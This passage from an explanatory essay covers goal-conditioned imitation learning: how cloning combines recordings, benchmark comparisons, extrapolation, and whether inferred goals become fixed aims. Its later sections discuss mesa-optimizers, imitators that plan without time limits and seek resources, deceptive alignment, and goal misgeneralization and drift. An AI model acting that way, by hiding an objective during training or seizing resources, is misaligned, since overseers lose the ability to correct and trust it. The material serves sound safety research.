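$$-\sum_{s,a,g} n(s,a,g)\,\log \pi(a \mid s, g)$$

For the pair (A, C), every count is zero, so the loss would be the same whether the policy went east, went north or chose between them at random. More recordings of the same three trips would increase the other counts but leave these at zero.

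A network's behavior at A therefore depends on the rule it happened to learn for the other pairs. "Go east if the goal is B, and otherwise go north" fits every recording but sends the traveler to D. "At A, go north only if the goal is D" fits equally well and gives the right answer.

A policy can succeed on a new pair of starting state and goal while ignoring the goal. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, trained transformers on recordings from a world with five states, then tested them on a starting state and goal that no recording connected. In three of ten training runs, the transformer succeeded because it had learned to ignore the goal in the starting state and always take the same action there, which happened to be right. In the other seven, it ignored the state and always took the same action for that goal, and it failed.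 When the researchers changed the data so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed.

In larger mazes, Ghugare and colleagues divided the recordings into regions with only small overlaps and tested trips from one region to another. Two common forms of goal-conditioned cloning did poorly on these trips. Ten times as much data barely helped one of them, a transformer, and extra layers made no difference. They also found that an older set of maze datasets, intended to test this ability, contained most of the test pairs, which may explain why cloning had seemed to succeed on them.

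An imitator that is given no goal and receives only the current state mixes all the demonstrators' habits at B, so after arriving from A it sometimes continues to C. The same lack of history causes the mismatched leans and turns in the corridor. An imitator that used the history to infer that the traveler wanted B would stop there. This inference would make it better at predicting the demonstrators but less likely to produce the new route from A through B to C.

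*Learning to Generalize Across Long-Horizon Tasks from Human Demonstrations* (2020) used such accidental combinations. It first trained a policy that was not conditioned on a goal and ran it to generate trajectories that switched between demonstrated behaviors. It then trained a goal-conditioned policy on those trajectories. On a real robot, the second policy succeeded significantly more often than one cloned from the original demonstrations.

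Ghugare and colleagues create the missing pairs without running a policy. They group similar states, pick a recorded goal, find another recording that passes through that goal's group, and replace the goal with a later state from that recording. The step "at A, go east to reach B" can then also become "at A, go east to reach C". This relabeling raised the success of one cloning method on five of six maze tasks. The relabeling relies on nearby states leading to similar places, so two points on opposite sides of a thin wall could produce a false label.

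Temporal-difference methods in reinforcement learning solve the problem by passing values backward. Suppose reaching C from B is worth 1 and each earlier step is worth 0.9 times as much. Going east from A is then worth 0.9, because it leads to B. Going north is worth nothing, because no recording leads from D to C. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) addresses the same problem by supplementing supervised learning with an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal.

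### How well cloning combines recordings

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. Some of its maze datasets contain only short trips of at most four cells, and a test route may require joining up to eight of these trips. Other datasets contain long trips through the same mazes. The table gives success rates for a simulated four-legged robot. HIQL is a reinforcement learning method that learns values and uses them to choose intermediate goals.

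| Maze | Cloning, long trips | Cloning, short trips | HIQL, long trips | HIQL, short trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 29% | 45% | 96% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 3% | 91% | 67% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 65% | 2% |

In the large maze, HIQL reached 67% with the same short trips from which cloning reached 3%, so the recordings contained enough information to find the routes. Joining recordings is only one of cloning's difficulties. It also did poorly with long trips, and in the medium maze it did better with short trips than with long ones. The gap was wider in a puzzle where a robot arm presses buttons that switch their own color and their neighbors'. From recordings of random presses on a three-by-three board, cloning solved 2% of the test puzzles and a reinforcement learning method solved 95%.

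Two methods from 2025 try to give cloning this ability by changing how it represents goals. If the policy represents C much like B, then a traveler at A who is told to go to C will do what demonstrators did on the way to B. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, add a second loss in which a network predicts the representation of a later state:

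$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(\psi(\phi(s_t)),\, \phi(s_{t+k})\big)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ turns a state into its representation, $\psi$ makes the prediction, $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and $k$ is a random number of steps that is usually small but sometimes large. States that lead to one another end up with similar representations, even when the path between them spans several recordings. The representations can't be identical, because at B the policy still has to distinguish "stop here" from "go on to C".

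Adding the extra loss raised average success across eight OGBench datasets from 26% for plain cloning to 35%. In the large maze with short trips, success rose from 3% to 19%, still far below HIQL. Lawson and colleagues chose the weight of the extra loss separately for each dataset and reported the best result, which favors methods with such a weight to tune. Success fell as goals moved beyond the four cells that a single recording covers, and in the giant maze no method they compared reached the distant goals.

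*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related loss that pulls together the representations of states from the same recording and pushes apart those of randomly paired states. Lawson and colleagues point out that this loss only ever pushes A and C apart, because the two never occur in the same recording. In their comparison, it averaged 27%, barely above plain cloning.

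It did much better on a real robot arm. Myers and colleagues trained their system on more than 50,000 recordings and tested it on instructions that combined steps similar to recorded tasks in new ways. The table compares their method with the same system without the temporal loss, with plain cloning, and with Octo, a policy trained on a larger collection that includes all of these recordings.

| Instructions | With temporal loss | Without it | Plain cloning | Octo |
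|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several similar steps | 89% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Several food items | 83% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Steps that depend on earlier ones | 60% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

Each row covers only three or four tasks, and the uncertainty for a single task was often 10 to 20 percentage points. But the gap between the second and third columns is large, and they differ only in the temporal loss. With goal images instead of instructions, the method succeeded on 60% of trials with food items and 43% of those with dependent steps.

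Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It assumes that the policy already acts by inferring intermediate waypoints. With actions scaled from 0 to 1, it allows the squared error to rise by 0.25 on tasks twice as long as the demonstrations. A policy that always chose 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25.

On the map of the town, both groups of demonstrators pass through exactly the same point, B, which also makes the problem look easier than it is. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path almost never does. In most realistic tasks no two recordings share a state, so any method has to treat similar states as interchangeable.

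In one experiment, agents were trained to carry boxes between neighboring quarters of a grid, then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, even with temporal-difference learning. An agent might carry one box all the way while others were still partway there, creating a layout that never appeared in training. These agents learned by acting rather than by cloning, and larger networks helped them a great deal, but did not help Ghugare and colleagues' transformer as much.

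A traveler couldn't work out how to get to C by interpolating between B and D. Unless the imitator succeeds by luck, for example by ignoring the goal, a new combination requires something that connects C to B, whether in the goal's representation, a learned value or relabeled data. The imitator can use any of these without knowing why anyone went to B.

### Beyond the demonstrated range

To test extrapolation, Sreeramdass and colleagues trained on the second and fourth of the five demonstrated values and tested on the first and fifth. The running robot learned from speeds of 2 and 4 meters per second and had to reach 1 and 5. The table gives the average miss with 50 random codes.

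| What varies | Gap to nearest training value | InfoGAIL's miss | GSD's miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed | 1 m/s | 0.70 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Distance when changing lanes | 7.4 m | 3.9 m | 0.7 m |
| Place to put an object | 16 cm | 6.8 cm | 1.8 cm |

On the second and third tasks, GSD covered about nine-tenths of the gap. On running it covered about half, and its average miss was nine times as large as in the interpolation test. Sreeramdass and colleagues suggest that this is because gaits differ too much between speeds. An arm can put an object 16 cm farther by continuing a familiar movement, but a robot may need a different gait to run faster.

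The imitator had also practiced in a simulator, which let it learn what its body could do. No method that learned only from recordings matched GSD at extrapolation, even on the driving task, where several had matched it at interpolation.

Two of the three tasks vary how the imitator acts rather than what it is trying to achieve. Only the placement task varies something like a destination. As before, the user can't request a value directly and has to try codes and measure the results. InfoGAIL's own experiment with an equal mix of two codes interpolated between two lanes, so it provides little evidence about going outside them.

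Some goals that seem to lie beyond the range are new combinations of familiar skills. In another test by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, training always began with some boxes in place, so the agent never had to move all of them until the test. Several agents did well, including some trained without temporal-difference learning. Moving a third box repeats a familiar skill, whereas running at 5 meters per second may need a skill that no recording contains.

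A representation of the goal can indicate which direction is "faster", but it can't supply the gait. Outside the demonstrated range, the imitator succeeds only if its familiar gait still works or it finds a new one through practice.

### A new kind of task

A robot told to leave by the hatch has to understand the instruction, which no demonstration illustrates, and then climb down. Pretraining on text or images may teach it what a hatch is, while demonstrations teach it how to move.

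In BC-Z (2021), an early large test, Jang, Irpan and colleagues trained a real robot on more than 100 tasks. They specified new tasks with pretrained representations of language or with videos of people. The robot performed 24 unseen tasks with an average success rate of 44%. That figure reflects gains from both the pretraining and the variety of the demonstrations.

Myers and colleagues' results separate the two a little further. To follow an instruction to put "the food items" in a container, the robot must classify both a banana and a piece of sushi as food, and a pretrained language network could supply that information. But the version without the temporal loss failed in every trial with food items, even though it had the same language network and recordings. Octo had far more robot data and succeeded in 7% of those trials. So neither pretrained language nor a larger collection of demonstrations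 was enough by itself. Every version used the pretrained network, so the comparison doesn't measure how much it contributed.

The *Demo-JEPA* experiments suggested that demonstrating a variety of tasks helps more than recording each task many times. They also suggested that when robots fail at unseen tasks, they usually understand the task but can't carry it out.

An "unseen" task can be close to the training data or far from it. Closing a laptop is a new task for a robot that has only closed boxes, but the movement is nearly the same, and a policy could succeed by treating the laptop as a kind of box. Twisting off a lid is a larger step for a robot that has never twisted anything. In both cases the robot needs a representation that connects the new instruction to something it can do. It could then close the laptop by interpolating between familiar movements, but it would have to learn the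 twisting movement from other training data or from practice.

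## Does a goal inferred from demonstrators become the imitator's own?

A robot can follow an instruction to twist off a lid without having any lasting tendency to open jars. While it works, its behavior may look the same as that of a robot that opens every jar it finds. An observer could distinguish the two only by changing the instruction or giving the robots new evidence about what someone wants.

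### A variable or a fixed aim

An imitator may represent a goal as a variable that it computes from the evidence and uses to choose its behavior. If a visitor who has been heading for the left exit turns around, the guide robot's variable changes and so does its route. A fixed aim, by contrast, guides a system in every situation, so a robot that always aimed for the right exit would go there whoever it was guiding. The difference can be hard to see within a single episode, because an imitator that commits to its own guess also stops responding to evidence.

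Training on demonstrations with mixed goals penalizes a fixed aim because it mispredicts demonstrators who wanted something else. In the original corridor, an imitator with the fixed aim of leaving by the right exit would turn right with probability 0.95. Its average loss at the turn would be 0.29 bits for demonstrators who wanted the right exit and 4.11 bits for those who wanted the left, or 2.2 bits overall. The loss would be 1 bit for an imitator that ignored goals and 0.58 bits for one that inferred the goal from the lean. Training could lower the 2.2 bits by making right turns less likely, but this lowers the loss most when the imitator turns left and right equally often, and then it no longer has an aim.

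The penalty depends on how evenly the goals are mixed. If 99% of demonstrators wanted the right exit, the penalty for always aiming for it would be only about 0.001 bits relative to the best prediction from the current state. An aim that all the demonstrators shared carries no penalty. Everyone in the corridor wanted to leave the building, so an imitator could acquire that as a fixed aim and still predict left-goers and right-goers equally well.

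Several outcomes are possible even when the demonstrations mix goals evenly. The imitator may learn a planner that works for any goal, including a wrong one. It may copy the demonstrators with an error that matters only in new situations. Or it may have an aim of its own that happens to produce good imitation during training.

### Search inside a trained model

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and its objective is called the mesa-objective. The definition depends on how a system computes rather than what it achieves, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in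 without searching for ways to do so.

Goal inference alone therefore doesn't make an imitator a mesa-optimizer. Neither tallying leans nor looking up the usual habits of people who want the left exit involves search. An imitator would be a mesa-optimizer if it compared possible routes to the inferred exit and chose the best.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might favor search. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. If the model does $x$ bits of search when it acts, and producing such a model costs $f(x)$ bits of the budget, each situation receives

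$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Training has to divide what remains of its budget among all $N$ situations, whereas the model can apply its own search to whichever situation it is in. More search therefore pays as long as another bit of it costs training less than $N$ bits. A wide range of goals and starting positions would presumably raise $N$. Human demonstrators may add to the effect, because predicting people who plan may require something like planning, which the model could then reuse.

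If demonstrators have many goals, the most useful planner takes the goal as an input. Its mesa-objective would then change with the demonstrator. That removes the problem of a single fixed goal, but a wrong input would direct the same planning ability at the wrong goal.

### A copy of planning with a mistake in it

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that an imitator may learn a person's planning process incorrectly. A flexible model that favors simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should come to approximate the process behind them, including planning, but the copy is unlikely to be exact. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the AI might infer the same kind of planning without the limit. The AI would then probably have instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any other goal.

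Demonstrations may not show how far ahead the demonstrators plan. Suppose the demonstrators never plan more than an hour ahead, and every recorded trip takes a few minutes. A planner with no time limit would take the same routes, so the cloning loss would be the same for both. Given a job that lasts a month, the unlimited planner might begin by collecting the keys to every door. This problem resembles reward ambiguity, except that the imitator is wrong about how far ahead the demonstrator plans rather than what the demonstrator wants.

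Krueger is unsure how much this matters and gives some counterarguments. Mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless, and designers could restrict the model to forms that can't plan. People may also base decisions on context that the model lacks, so its solution may look very different from theirs.

One reply to his post was that a Bayesian predictor would discard the dangerous hypotheses at once, because a demonstrator with superhuman planning ability would have done things like taking over the world, and the recorded humans did not. The hypothesis of human-like planning toward a slightly wrong goal might survive, but that is much less alarming. He considered this a very good argument, but he pictured the learner as a neural network, which might learn to plan in general before it learned the human limits and shortcuts, so there could be a dangerous period during training. Another reply was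 that a discriminator could detect an imitator that planned unlike a human, but he doubted that anyone would have a good enough one in practice.

The evidence rules out a wrong planner faster when its choices differ from a human's more often, and the odds don't change if the recordings contain no choices where the two differ. If the limited planner takes some action with probability 0.95 and the unlimited one with probability 0.05, each recorded choice of this kind shifts the odds toward the correct planner by 3.8 bits on average. Five such choices give about 19 bits, or odds of more than 500,000 to 1.

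The same applies when the imitator gets the goal wrong, as it could with the people who went left, who may have wanted either their parked cars or the sunny exit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that an agent trained in an environment that fits two goals can competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralization.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found this in reinforcement learning agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds. Agents were more robust when the training method favored worlds with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score.

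### The case for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be imitating humans extremely poorly, whereas training pushes it toward behavior indistinguishable from a human's.

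One objection is that nobody in the data has had such power, so the data don't show what people would do with it. Some would surely use it to subjugate everyone else. This objection is reasonable against a general claim that imitators are safe, but weaker against a claim that they won't cause human extinction, because even a tyrant usually wants people to rule.

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as saying that "accomplish X" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". They answer that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and that a model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few would be more complicated than one that always acts like a human. They add that if acting optimally means taking over the world to ensure success, no human has done so in any context. They also doubt that training would stop at a model that was slightly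 wrong, because an advanced algorithm would probably make any small change that explained the data better.

These answers work best against an extreme planner. Because the time limit would be missing in every context, its absence wouldn't complicate the model. Adding the limit would improve predictions only if some recorded choice depended on it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether ordinary recordings contain enough choices that an unlimited planner would make differently.

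Another objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects. If the goal were to have computers manufactured and the available actions were sending emails, the subroutine would return a list of emails, but another part of the system would have to send them. In a robot policy, the planner's output may go straight to the motors. Even then, the plan would serve whatever goal the rest of the network supplied, so the danger comes mainly from that goal.

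An imitator might treat its input as part of a story. Gwern Branwen describes a model that takes its past actions to be the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues it. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone arranges it. They add that the imitator would write what a human author would, and that no human author knows a plan that would work.

### Aims that produce good imitation

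Training on demonstrators with mixed goals doesn't penalize an aim that leads the imitator to predict every demonstrator correctly, and accurate prediction could itself be such an aim. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor has to choose what to attend to, that these choices serve the goal of accuracy, and that a system with almost any goal does best by first taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part of the predictor that makes these choices has only ever affected the computation around it. The simplest model of its own effects that fits this history covers only that computation, so it would have no basis for planning to change the outside world.

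Deceptive alignment is a more worrying possibility. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer has some other objective, behaves well during training so that training won't change that objective, and then pursues it once in use. It could have the same training loss as an imitator with no such objective.

Cohen and Hutter note that the original argument for deceptive alignment used examples from reinforcement learning, and they see two problems with applying it to imitation. First, training keeps a part of the network only if it improves predictions, and improving predictions doesn't require a model of anything beyond the next update. Second, the network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the deceptive part would only approve this output, which is a trivial task, so further training should replace the deceptive part with a constant or put its parameters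 to better use. They acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and needs more care if the two parts share parameters.

### When later training narrows the goals

The most advanced language models are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive model, and shows that this safeguard can fail. These models may therefore be unsafe even if imitation is safe.

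Later training may also turn a variable into something closer to an aim. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters with different goals. They call this ability a sort of "meta-agency" because it can serve any choice of goals. Training on conversations then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

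In one test of how far the Assistant's preferences extend, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to complete the user's words rather than the Assistant's. In one example, it chose the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. It also favored the preferred task across 50 versions of the test, while the pretrained model it was built from typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

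This could mean that the network itself acquired the preference, which would be close to a fixed aim. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the model may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The later training involved more than imitation, so the result doesn't show that cloning alone would have the same effect.

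*Value Drifts* (2025) studied supervised fine-tuning, which does resemble cloning because a model learns to reproduce example responses. Models largely kept the stances they acquired in this stage when the researchers then trained them on two popular preference datasets. But these were stances on topics such as abortion, not goals that guide a sequence of actions.

### Training on one goal and then another

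Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly which goals persist. They trained agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained 96 of the 108 agents in their main analysis on a second object, which for some agents was the same as the first. The tests put two objects in each maze, including colors and shapes that no agent had trained on.

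The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. When both goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the goal's features only until the goal is attractive enough. If every feature is equally easy to learn, the values $w$ change to

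$$w' = w + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ has a one for each feature of the goal and zeros elsewhere, and $c$ is the total value at which learning stops. Suppose $c$ is 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A red ring is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "ring". "Cross" keeps its value of 1, twice that of "ring", even though the latest goal was a ring.

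However, each stage of training had only one goal, so training did not penalize agents for pursuing a fixed goal the way mixed demonstrations do. The agents also learned from rewards instead of demonstrations, and Brown and Young used one architecture and one random seed per agent.

A language model agent's goal can also remain open to change after training. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents choose repeatedly between two goals in a simulated stock-trading task, with instructions that made the correct choice fairly clear. Newer models consistently kept to the instructed goal in the original setup but often drifted from it under pressure from other material in their context. The goal still behaved partly like a variable, although the agents got it from instructions rather than inferring it from anyone's behavior.

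These experiments don't settle whether an inferred goal becomes the imitator's own, because none of them trains an imitator on demonstrators with different goals and then tests whether it keeps pursuing one of those goals when the evidence points to another.
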